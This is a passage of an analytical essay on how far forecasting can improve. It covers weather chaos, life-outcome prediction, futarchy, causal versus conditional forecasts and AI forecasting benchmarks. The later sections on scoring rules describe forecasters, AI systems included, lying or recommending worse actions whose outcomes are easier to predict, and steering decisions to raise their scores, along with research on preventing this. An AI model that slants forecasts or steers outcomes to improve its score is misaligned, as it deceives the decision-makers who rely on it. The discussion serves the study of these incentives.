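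Machine-learning weather models, which learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, allow another kind of test. A computer can calculate how each detail of the starting state affects the error of the forecast. Vonich and Hakim (2025) used this property of the model GraphCast in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the recorded state of the atmosphere until the forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement error, and they reduced the ten-day error by 86% on average. In 61 cases that they adjusted over a longer period, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days, about twice the supposed limit.

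Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments use the weather of the following weeks. Vonich and Hakim presented them as proof that starting states exist from which long forecasts succeed, and inferred that the atmosphere is probably predictable at large scales for at least 30 days. But adjusting a starting state to fit known weather can also make a faulty model forecast well from a wrong starting state. When Vonich and Hakim ran a different model, Pangu-Weather, from the adjusted states, its error fell by at most 21%, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. So a good part of the adjustment probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

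In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) weakened the inference further by adjusting the model instead of the starting state, again with hindsight. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% when they adjusted only the starting state, so a good match with later weather doesn't show that the adjusted starting state was closer to the truth. They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. This reduced the error by 31% and 21% respectively, which is better evidence of a more accurate starting state but little evidence about forecasts for day 30. They now doubt their earlier interpretation, because the adjustments may have fitted chance features of each month's weather.

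It is also unclear whether such models can test the limit, because they lack the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described, and so can't show that the atmosphere lacks it too. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The omission seems to make the models more accurate. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that moves one hour at a time, in which small errors grow more like they do in physics-based models, managed only 2.0 days. But the one-hour version also needs 24 times as many steps and may add some error at each one, so the missing detail may not explain the whole difference.

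Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI weather models for a simulated year in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* and found that, in ordinary use, such models do well for up to about 15 days but often become unstable in longer runs. About two weeks therefore remains the best estimate of how far ahead any system could forecast a particular day's weather. Beyond that, a forecaster has to rely on seasonal averages and slow influences such as ocean temperatures. In January, a superintelligent forecaster could say how often fog closes a strait in March, but not whether fog will close it on 9 March.

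Chaos limits forecasts only of outcomes that depend on chaotic details, so a forecaster who cannot predict rain three weeks ahead can still be sure that July will be warmer than January. If the blockade of the cabinet's port depends on whether two ships collide in the seventh week, and the collision depends on fog, no forecaster can do better than a probability. But if the neighbouring power's leaders want a pretext and would soon find one without the collision, the fog hardly affects whether they blockade the port.

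### Predicting individual lives

Nobody has measured a doubling time for errors in forecasts about people. One alternative is to give many forecasters the same data and see how well the best of them do. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised a competition to do this, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The data came from the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which follows children born in large American cities around 2000.

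The teams received almost 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine. They also received some of the families' outcomes at age 15, which they used to build their models, and then predicted the outcomes that the organisers had held back. The six outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether it had been evicted, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The organisers measured accuracy by

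R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions / squared error of always predicting the average)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than predicting the average every time. The sorting forecaster, who could tell the riskier maritime disputes from the rest, has an R² of about 0.42. The best of the 160 teams reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple benchmark model with only four variables did almost as well.

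Salganik and colleagues also found that the size of the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique. If some teams had reasoned much better than others, their errors should have differed more, so the teams had probably extracted nearly everything they could from the data. But we can't tell from the competition how much of the remaining error was chance. The data ended six years before the outcomes, so they left out later events, such as a factory closing when the child was 12. They also covered few families for so many variables, which makes subtle patterns hard to find. A superintelligent forecaster would probably have gained little from the same data, but it might have gained a lot from records that the teams never saw.

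### Forecasts over decades

The main evidence on forecasts that look years or decades ahead comes from human forecasters. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the experts in Tetlock's early research became less accurate the further ahead they forecast, and were close to chance by about five years. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), by Tetlock and three colleagues, examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which national borders would change.

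The study deliberately used subjects that change slowly, which makes a great difference over 25 years. If a border has a 0.5% chance of changing in any year, the chance that it survives unchanged for 25 years is 0.995²⁵, or about 88%. If a government has a 20% chance of losing power in any year, its chance of lasting that long is 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4%. A forecaster can therefore be confident that the government will have gone, but can't infer from this who will be in power or what they will want. The result on nuclear weapons shows that knowledge of a subject can remain useful for decades, but it depends on very few events, since only a handful of countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period.

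Alexander points out that the study covers only humans. He suggests removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI and asking it to forecast them, so that researchers could check forecasts spanning decades without waiting for the outcomes. It would be hard to ensure that no later knowledge leaked in.

### The dispute over headroom

Daniel Reeves, who writes the AI newsletter AGI Friday, thinks the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (July 2026), he compared most predictions to forecasting next month's weather. A game between two top teams is roughly a coin flip, and he thinks a smarter forecaster can do little better than give the favourite 60%.

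Reeves's evidence is *Prediction Without Markets*, a 2010 study he wrote with Sharad Goel and others. It compared prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models on American football, baseball and cinema takings. The markets were more accurate, but their root-mean-square error was only about 3% lower for sport and 6% lower for films. For yes/no questions, this error is the square root of the Brier score, so a 3% improvement would lower a Brier score of 0.240 to about 0.226. Reeves argues that if thousands of people with money at stake can barely beat a model with two or three inputs, there is not much left to know.

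The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (August 2026). He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will become far better at forecasting than the best humans, and about a 30% chance that it will level off at or slightly above them.

One of his objections is that a small percentage improvement can be a large advance. By his figures, a sports model that used only which team was playing at home improved by 0.8 percentage points when it also used each team's win-loss record. The market added another 0.4 points, half as much as the model gained from information about how good the teams were. These figures and the 3% seem to come from different comparisons, because the typical error in forecasting a game is nearly 50 points, and 0.4 is less than 1% of that. The simple model for films already used the number of screens and the volume of internet searches,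 which separate an obscure film from a blockbuster.

A stronger objection is that sport is designed to be unpredictable. Leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because few people would watch a contest with a known winner, whereas nobody designs world politics to be unpredictable. Alexander calculates that markets in the sports data beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 on the Brier score, while professional forecasters on Metaculus, where questions are mostly geopolitical, beat it by 0.13. He concludes that the professionals have already removed three times as much uncertainty as the sports results suggest is possible.

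That comparison proves less than it seems to, because much of the 0.13 could come from knowing that dramatic events are rare. The constant forecaster, who said 12% for every dispute, scored 0.144 better than a forecast of 50% without distinguishing between disputes. The 0.13 does show that limits measured in sport don't apply to politics, but not how much political forecasts could still improve.

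To estimate that room, Alexander uses a rough scale on which always saying 50% scores −20, the best AI forecasting systems 30, professional superforecasters 35, the best team under ideal conditions 40 to 50, and perfect foresight 100. He then asks how high AI would get if its advance over humans equalled some earlier advance:

- If it equalled the advance from simple statistical models to prediction markets in the 2010 study, AI would reach 56.
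- If it equalled the advance from professional superforecasters to Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters, AI would reach 65.

He also considers chess, where computers first beat the world champion in 1997 and have since moved far out of reach.

Alexander acknowledges that these comparisons involve a lot of guesswork, and he estimated some points on the scale with what he calls "napkin-math". The first comparison converts results about sport and films into a scale for politics, even though scores from different sets of questions don't convert reliably. The second relies on Samotsvety's own account of its record, which he describes as generous. A more basic problem is that the size of an earlier advance isn't evidence about where the limit lies. Chess is an especially favourable comparison because both players see the whole board and the game involves no chance, so only reasoning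 limits the result.

Comparing two equally accurate forecasters can show the least by which their forecasts could improve. If both had reached the limit of what the available information allows, they would give the same probability on every question. If they disagree, the average of their forecasts is more accurate than either one, so each fell short of the limit by at least the amount of that improvement. The actual shortfall could be larger, because both may lack the same knowledge. *AIA Forecaster* reports that combining its system's forecasts with market prices was more accurate than using market prices alone. If this result holds up, prices on those questions had not reached the limit.

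Reeves and Alexander disagree less than their headlines suggest. Reeves accepts that AI may become slightly superhuman at forecasting. He limits his claim to the next couple of years and says "all bets are off" for an actual superintelligence. Alexander argues that even modest gains, perhaps 4 to 12 percentage points on prediction markets, would be very useful in practice. The evidence supports some room to improve on today's best forecasters, but neither man has a reliable way to measure how much, and Alexander's 70% is best read as a considered guess.

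### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argued that much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible and that humans are already close to the limit. Prospect reports that they also expect AI to remain bad at predicting rare and surprising events such as revolutions.

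The results of 2026 have not refuted Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because AI systems have drawn level with superforecasters on ForecastBench and with a team of professionals on FutureEval but have not meaningfully outperformed them. Both sides would expect a draw at this point. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about why AI will not pull ahead, its progress should now slow sharply. If the AI team instead led the professionals by 10 points for several seasons, the prediction would be very hard to defend, at least if the lead held on the geopolitical questions alone. A lead of that size is equivalent to giving the actual outcome about 77% where the professionals gave it 70%.

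The wording leaves some room for argument because it sets no date and doesn't define "meaningfully". Letting the humans use automated tools may also become a problem, because a team that can consult the best AI forecasting system will rarely fall far behind it. A fair test would have to specify which tools the humans may use.

Reeves expects the prediction to come true but thinks it is a poor test of the wider thesis. In AGI Friday he compares it to predicting that AI won't beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. If the remaining uncertainty about world events is mostly chance, AI could be far better than humans at most other tasks and still be only slightly better at forecasting.

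### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that part of the future is unpredictable in principle, whatever the forecaster's abilities. The core of his argument, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
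3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

His target was the belief that history follows laws from which a social science could predict its course, as Marxists claimed.

The first premise is hard to deny over long periods, since no account of the twentieth century could leave out nuclear weapons or antibiotics. It matters much less over 90 days, because if the neighbouring power blockades the port, it will use ships and knowledge it already has. Popper similarly held that his argument rules out predictions of history only to the extent that new knowledge affects events, and that it leaves room for other social predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under stated conditions.

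The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Someone in 1900 who predicted the full content of Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity would have had the theory in 1900, so it would no longer have been future knowledge. Popper also argued that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict all its own future results, because it would need to have those results before it obtained them.

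The best reply is that a forecaster can often predict that a discovery will happen, and roughly what it will do, without knowing its content. An engineer can extend a trend in battery prices without knowing which chemistry will continue it. Similarly, people can give meaningful odds on a proof that none of them could write. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, leading forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. He lists this among the forecasts that underestimated AI, which suggests that such forecasts can also be badly wrong.

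Another reply is that a system that can't predict its own results could still predict someone else's. A superintelligent forecaster might work out the discoveries humans would make in the next decade by making them first. But it still wouldn't know its own later discoveries, which would also change history if people used them. The more of the world's new knowledge such a system produced, the more of the future would depend on results it didn't yet have.

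Popper's argument therefore holds against detailed long-range predictions of history, but not against probability estimates. A forecaster in 1930 might reasonably have given good odds that physics would produce a powerful new weapon within 50 years. Describing how nuclear deterrence would work would have been far harder, because that depended on what the weapon turned out to be.

### What limits different kinds of question

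Questions are hard to forecast for different reasons. The table lists four kinds of obstacle, with examples and the evidence that would show which one applies.

| Main limit | Example | Evidence for this limit | What would improve the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaos | Whether fog will close a strait on a given day two months from now | Much better measurement adds only a few days | Almost nothing |
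| Missing data | Whether a particular family will be evicted within six years | Very different methods make similar errors on the same cases | Collecting new data |
| Deliberate secrecy | Whether a government has already ordered a blockade | Insiders know the answer | Spies, leaks, or inference from traces |
| Reasoning | Whether a new technology will become cheaper than the old one | Forecasters with the same information disagree, and the same ones keep doing better | A better forecaster |

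A superintelligent forecaster would gain most on questions in the last row. Alexander suggests that one such question is whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, because a genius who fully understood both AI and economics could know almost everything relevant to it. This seems too strong, since the outcome also depends on laws that future parliaments will pass, wars that may interrupt the supply of computer chips, and discoveries of the kind Popper had in mind. Better reasoning would help a great deal, but much would remain uncertain.

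Better reasoning can also partly overcome secrecy, because secret preparations leave traces. Suppose the cabinet's forecast of a blockade is 12%, and the neighbouring navy then cancels all leave. If cancelled leave is five times as likely when a blockade is coming as when it is not, the odds rise from 12:88 to 60:88, and the probability becomes about 41%. A second, equally strong and independent trace would raise it to about 77%. A forecaster that could notice and correctly weigh hundreds of faint traces might learn a secret that no single source reveals. But if the neighbouring power also cancels leave when it has no plan to attack, the factor of five falls towards one and the trace loses its value.

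Several of these limits apply to most important questions, and which ones matter most depends on the deadline. For a blockade within 90 days, much of the uncertainty is about what a few people have decided and how to interpret their preparations, so a better forecaster could justify a probability well above or below 12%. Accidents and new technology matter far more for a blockade within ten years. Even a complete copy of the neighbouring government's files would leave much of that uncertainty, because the people who will make the decision may not be in office yet.

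## Forecasting the effects of one's own choices

Suppose a cabinet is considering mobilising its armed forces and asks how likely war is if it does. This could mean how often war follows when states in this position mobilise, or how much mobilising would change the chance of war. The cabinet needs to know the second, but historical records and prediction markets mostly show how often mobilisation and war occur together. Even a perfectly accurate figure of that kind can lead the cabinet to the wrong decision.

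### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast, written P(Y given A), is the probability of an outcome Y given that someone observes an event or action A. A causal forecast, written P(Y given do(A)), is the probability of Y if a decision-maker sets A directly, so that A no longer carries any information about its usual causes.

For example, imagine 10,000 crises, with a high threat from the other side in 20% of them. States mobilise in 90% of the high-threat crises and 10% of the low-threat ones. At either level of threat, mobilising cuts the chance of war by a fifth because it deters some attacks.

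| Crises | Number | Wars | Share ending in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threat, state mobilises | 1,800 | 720 | 40% |
| High threat, state does not mobilise | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Low threat, state mobilises | 800 | 32 | 4% |
| Low threat, state does not mobilise | 7,200 | 360 | 5% |
| All with mobilisation | 2,600 | 752 | 28.9% |
| All without mobilisation | 7,400 | 460 | 6.2% |

Mobilising lowers the chance of war at both levels of threat. Yet in the conditional forecasts, shown in the last two rows, war is more than four times as likely when a state mobilises as when it does nothing, because states mostly mobilise when they are already in danger. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a common cause, here the threat, influences both the action and the outcome.

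The two kinds of forecast use the same war rates but weight them differently:

P(war given mobilised) = 0.692 × 0.40 + 0.308 × 0.04 = 28.9%

P(war given do(mobilise)) = 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.04 = 11.2%

P(war given do(not mobilise)) = 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 14.0%

The 0.692 is the share of mobilised crises in which the threat was high (1,800 of 2,600). An outsider who hears that a state has mobilised should use this figure, because the news is evidence of a high threat. But a state doesn't raise the threat by deciding to mobilise, so the probability of a high threat in the causal forecast stays at the original 0.20.

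A state that mistook the conditional forecasts for the effects of its choice would stop mobilising, hoping to reduce its risk of war to 6.2%, but its risk would be 14.0%. Over the 10,000 crises, never mobilising would lead to 1,400 wars, compared with 1,212 under the old practice and 1,120 if states always mobilised.

Ordinary scoring would not expose the mistake of treating a conditional probability as a causal one. A forecaster who gives 28.9% whenever a state mobilises is perfectly calibrated. One who gives the causal figure of 11.2% for the same crises has a Brier score worse by (0.289 − 0.112)², or about 0.031. A good record on conditional questions is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can predict what an action would do.

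The two forecasts agree if the cabinet knows the threat level and tells the forecaster. The cabinet then compares 40% with 50%, or 4% with 5%, and mobilising is better in both cases. This also makes an old dispute in philosophy less important in practice. Evidential decision theorists hold that a rational agent should choose by conditional probabilities, while causal decision theorists hold that it should use causal ones. But evidential theorists condition on everything the agent knows, so both theories favour mobilising once the cabinet knows the threat level. They still disagree about special cases such as Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction.

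### Futarchy and the confounding objection

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use prediction markets to choose between actions. His slides *Conditional Markets* include an example very close to the one above. People bet in one market on whether there will be war if the government moves troops, and in another on whether there will be war if it does not. Once the government decides, the exchange cancels and refunds all bets in the market for the rejected option. If a bet on war costs 29 cents in the market with troop movements and 6 cents in the market without them, this seems to be a reason not to move troops.

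Futarchy is Hanson's name for the use of such markets in government. Legislators define a numerical measure of national welfare, and traders bet on how high it will be with and without each proposed policy. In a mild version, the market can only block bills that traders expect to reduce welfare, while in the full version it determines which policies are adopted.

In 2015, the forum user Anders_H argued in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* that these markets estimate the wrong probabilities and could lead a futarchy to a bad decision. In 2022, the blogger Dynomight compared them in *Prediction market does not imply causation* to observational studies, which have the same weakness. A more combative post in 2025 made the argument widely known.

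Dynomight's post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* imagines a market on nuclear war that depends on whether President Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would rightly consider the danger of fighting between American and Russian forces. But they would also reason that a president who gave such an order must be in an aggressive mood and might do other dangerous things. The price would include that risk, although the no-fly zone would not cause it.

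Hanson has discussed this problem since 1999 under the name "decision selection bias". His main answer, in *Decision Selection Bias*, is that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision depends on information that market prices do not reflect. To prevent this, he suggests that the organisation either let the market make the decision or let people who have the decision-makers' information trade, so that prices reflect it. In either case, it should announce exactly when the decision will happen. He also plots a range of cases and concludes that serious distortions are rare.

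Decision-makers in companies may rarely know more than the traders in a prediction market, but those in security policy normally do. If a government's intelligence officers traded on what they knew, a neighbouring state could infer the secret from the price. The government could avoid that leak by giving the intelligence directly to an AI forecasting system that it runs privately.

### A test with two coins

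Dynomight uses a thought experiment to argue that letting the market decide doesn't solve the problem either. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B gives the same result on every flip, and nobody knows which, but there is a 59% chance that it is heads. For each coin, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if it lands heads. The organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds everyone who bet on the other one.

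Coin A is slightly better, but a trader should pay more for coin B if she expects the market to learn before it closes whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it and she will win. Otherwise, its price will collapse, the organiser will not flip it and she will get her money back.

Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, and Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* discusses the result. Traders did bid coin B far above coin A. However, the organiser revealed coin B's nature 24 hours before the close, and the closing prices then ranked the coins correctly. The distortion affected only the early prices, which were not used to make the decision.

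Dynomight responded with a version in which the distortion lasts. Every day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and an equal chance that the organiser reveals the nature of coin B. Suppose a trader buys coin B at price U. Half the time the market closes first, the organiser flips coin B and the contract is worth 59 cents on average. The other half, the truth comes out first, and she either wins $1 or gets a refund. She breaks even when

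½ × (0.59 − U) + ½ × 0.59 × (1 − U) = 0

which gives U = 0.74. Since coin A costs 60 cents, a market that closes early picks the worse coin. That mistake costs only one percentage point, but by the same arithmetic a trick coin with only a 43% chance of heads would still cost more than coin A.

Hanson accepts that the prices in both versions are badly biased. He replies that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set prices and before someone decides, and that organisations can avoid this. If the time of the decision is uncertain, they can hold a new market just before each possible moment, with "wait" as a third option beside coin A and coin B. This works for the coins, but a cabinet in a crisis receives new intelligence every hour, so it would have to act on the prices immediately or run the market again.

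In the comments on the 2025 post, Dynomight asked Hanson whether market prices converge to causal probabilities. Hanson answered that they converge to the most profitable estimate, and that decision-makers should want that estimate. He did not say whether it was causal.

Random choice is a more robust remedy, for the same reason that medical trials assign treatments at random. Hanson suggests that a futarchy randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept. In the mobilisation example, this rule would block 130 of the 2,600 mobilisations. About 47 of those 130 crises (36.2%) would end in war, compared with 28.9% of the crises in which mobilisation went ahead, which correctly shows that mobilising makes war less likely.

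A reader of Hanson's post asked whether the bets would have to depend on the random rejection. In this example they would, because a contract on whether war follows if the state doesn't mobilise, for whatever reason, mixes the 130 blocked mobilisations with 7,400 crises in which the state never wanted to mobilise. Its fair price is only 6.7 cents, barely different from before. Hanson's simpler rule works when traders are sure that the government would otherwise accept the proposal, because then only the random draw can stop it.

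### Forecasts for actions that nobody takes

If the cabinet mobilises, nobody will find out whether war would have come without mobilisation, so predictions about the rejected option can't lower a forecaster's score. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the accuracy of prediction markets does not carry over to markets that make decisions, because traders can then influence the outcomes they are betting on. A single forecaster has the same problem if the cabinet follows its advice.

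*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a forecaster can profit by lying. A company will invest in either solar or wind energy, depending on which has the better chance of profit in a market's final forecast. The current forecast is 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees with the figure for wind but believes that the true chance for solar is only 1/3. The market pays experts for improving the existing forecast of the option that the company chooses. If the expert honestly reports 1/3 for solar, the company will choose wind, and the expert will earn nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. By reporting a figure for solar just above 2/5, the expert can keep the company on solar and expect to earn money for moving that forecast closer to 1/3.

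If the expert is honest, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because they left the wind forecast unchanged. If the expert corrects solar to 1/3 but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar. The expert then earns an expected 2/9 of a point for the correction, and the company gets a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5. The scoring rule is strictly proper, so it would reward honesty on an ordinary question. It fails here because the expert's forecasts also determine which forecast gets scored.

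Othman and Sandholm noticed this problem in 2010 and proved that no scoring rule makes full honesty the single best policy if the decision-maker always follows a fixed rule such as "take the action with the best forecast". Chen and colleagues extended the result to markets. Their proof compares two experts who disagree only about an action that the decision-maker will certainly not take. Both expect the same score from any report, so no scoring rule can give each of them a reason to report their own belief. Dynomight's post, written more than a decade later, contains a similar theorem about cancelled bets.

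The solution that Chen and colleagues offer is to give every action some chance of happening and to divide the score by that chance. If R(a) is the probability that the decision-maker takes action a, then

score = (1 / R(a)) × ordinary score for the forecast about a

A forecast about an unlikely action is rarely scored, but when it is, its score gets proportionately more weight. The two effects cancel, so the expert has the same incentives as if every action were tested. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one exam question per student, picks it at random and gives extra weight to questions less likely to be picked.

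The drawback is that the decision-maker must sometimes take an action that looks worse, perhaps even the worst one available. If the cabinet mobilises with probability 98% and stands down with probability 2%, the average risk of war rises by only 0.02 × 2.8, or about 0.06 percentage points. But the cabinet may also want honest forecasts about a pre-emptive strike, and no sane government would launch one at random. If the forecaster doesn't believe the government would do it, the incentive to forecast honestly disappears. Payments also become erratic, because the score for an action chosen with 2% probability must be multiplied by 50. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) adapts the method to tradable contracts, but the adapted version still requires random decisions and scaled-up payouts.

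In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a decision-maker who refuses to randomise and always follows the forecaster's recommendation. Rewarding accuracy is then dangerous, because the forecaster can score better by recommending a worse option whose outcome is easier to predict. Suppose the threat is high, so that mobilising leaves a 40% chance of war. A forecaster who recommends mobilising and honestly says 40% expects a Brier score of 0.24. If a third option made war certain, the forecaster could recommend it, forecast a 100% chance of war and get a perfect score of 0.

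They propose paying the forecaster in shares of the result. One of the simplest versions is

score = m × y − ½m²

where m is the value that the forecaster predicts for the recommended action and y is the value the decision-maker actually obtains. The forecaster in effect buys m shares, each of which pays y, for a total price of ½m². If the true expected value is v, the expected score is

m × v − ½m² = ½v² − ½(m − v)²

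The expected score is highest when m = v, so the forecaster does best by reporting the value honestly. That maximum, ½v², rises with v when v is positive, so the forecaster also does best by recommending the best action. If peace is worth 1 and war 0, mobilising has an expected value of 0.888 and gives the forecaster an average score of 0.394. Not mobilising has an expected value of 0.860 and gives an average score of 0.370.

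The cabinet gives up a lot of information in return. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a rule can strictly reward honesty only about which action is best, what its expected value is, and anything the decision-maker will privately observe. Suppose the cabinet values peace at 1, a blockade at 0.5 and war at 0, and the forecaster reports an expected value of 0.8. That could mean a 20% chance of war or a 40% chance of a blockade, which call for different preparations, and the forecaster has no incentive to say which. The cabinet must also express its goals as a number before it asks. If it consults several experts, it must not let them sell shares short, because anyone who profits from failure has a reason to give bad advice.

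All these results assume that the forecaster has no other stake in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) drops that assumption and proposes compensating experts for what they lose when the decision goes against their interests, so that they no longer gain by slanting the forecast. The decision-maker must then know those interests fairly well, which may be hard with a consultant and harder with an AI system.

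These problems can arise even if an AI forecasting system doesn't want money, because its developer may train it to get good scores. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) suggests training forecasters in competition, so that each gains only by doing better than the other. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision towards a predictable outcome if its rival can predict that outcome equally well. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to steer outcomes even when the environment rewarded it. The method also lets a decision-maker search a large set of actions for the best one, although choosing at random gives forecasters an additional incentive to be honest about the actions not taken. Nobody has shown that the method works for decisions as complicated as a mobilisation.

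### AI systems on conditional and causal questions

AI systems that forecast accurately on ordinary questions may be less accurate on conditional ones. The Forecasting Research Institute tested language models in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they partly misunderstood them. Its researchers described the result informally and without scores, so it's hard to say how large the gap was.

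In 2026 the institute's researchers still thought AI was worse than the top superforecasters at conditional forecasting, but they would not guess how it compared with an average intelligent person. They expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump and were preparing a larger test.

The researchers also pointed out that a system can build a causal forecast from many conditional ones. In the mobilisation example, it would estimate the chance of war for each combination of action and threat level, then weight the results by how likely each threat level is. Real crises have more than one confounding factor. Ten yes/no factors produce 1,024 combinations, so comparing two possible actions would take 2,048 forecasts. No team of humans would make that many, but an AI system could if its operator paid for the extra computing.

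This procedure works only if the list includes all the important common causes. If it leaves out the cabinet's secret intelligence, for example, the answer remains confounded. The procedure can also fail if the list includes the wrong factors. Suppose mobilisation prevents war by persuading the neighbouring power to withdraw its fleet. A system that compares only crises with the same fleet movements will conclude that mobilising does nothing, because it has held fixed the fleet movements that mobilising changes.

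Small errors can also change which action looks better. The causal forecasts in the example, 11.2% and 14.0%, differ by only 2.8 percentage points, so an error of three points on each could reverse their order, even though that accuracy would be excellent for an ordinary forecast. Errors that affect both forecasts equally would cancel, but nobody has measured how often that happens.

At least one company, FutureSearch, already uses a method of this kind. Its customer guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, tells customers to use the conditional tool for events outside their control and a separate function, decision(), for their own choices. That function forecasts the outcome of each option "under explicit intervention assumptions". FutureSearch is right to separate the two kinds of forecast, but no published studies test how well such tools predict the effects of a choice.

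Forecasts of a choice's effects are difficult to test in the real world because no one can observe what would have happened under a different choice. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, in which players build rival civilisations over hundreds of turns. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) stops a game at turn 60 and gives the forecaster a written report on each civilisation's cities, treasury, technology and wars. The forecaster then answers questions about turns 90 to 270. For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, let the game continue and score the forecast against what happens in the changed copy.

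The tests covered two changes to a game: switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. Nine language models forecast each outcome with and without being told of the change. Being told brought each model's average forecast closer to what happened in the altered game. The average gain ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

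These gains show that the models take an intervention into account, but some of the improvement may require little causal understanding. In the sample report, the richest civilisation has 455 gold, so an extra 500 more than doubles any treasury. A model that just added 500 to the reported figure could do better on questions about whether a treasury will pass some threshold. A change of government is a better test of causal understanding because its effects on trade, growth and war are indirect.

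A control experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the nine models, was less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added a condition that changed nothing, so conditional phrasing alone did not harm its forecasts. When the condition was the switch to a republic, its score worsened to 0.360, whereas always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model responds to the content of the condition and not just to the phrasing. It also suggests that the model responded badly, although the altered games may have been harder to predict. The nine models' gains don't rule out the same weakness, since forecasts can improve and still be poor.

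Lee and colleagues describe these experiments as demonstrations, not a full test of causal forecasting. The models date from 2025, and even on ordinary Freeciv questions the best of the nine scored only 0.220. The game's other civilisations follow fixed rules, while a real neighbouring power would study the cabinet's behaviour and adapt. The institute uses the game anyway, on the guess that the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting is similar in both settings, even if the real world is harder to forecast overall.

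The experiments have also not yet tested whether AI systems can avoid the mistake in the mobilisation example. The test would require many games in which civilisations chose for themselves whether to mobilise, along with copies in which the researchers made the choice. A system that understood the difference would forecast roughly 28.9% when the civilisation chose and 11.2% when the researchers did. Lee and colleagues describe how to collect both kinds of game, but their first release contains only the copies.

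## Forecasts that change the events they describe

Publishing a forecast can change how people act. If a respected AI forecasting system announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. Researchers call a forecast performative when its publication or use changes the chance of the event. There may be no probability the system could announce that would still be right once people have heard it. Rewarding accuracy may also be unsafe, because a forecaster can become more accurate by influencing what happens as well as by predicting it better.

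### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) made the idea famous with a story about an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is solvent and has plenty of cash, but one Wednesday a rumour spreads that it is about to fail. Depositors queue to take their money out, the queues alarm other depositors, and by the end of Thursday the bank is ruined. Merton observed that a public prediction about people becomes part of the situation they respond to, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. He thought wars could start the same way, when two nations believe war is inevitable and arm against each other.

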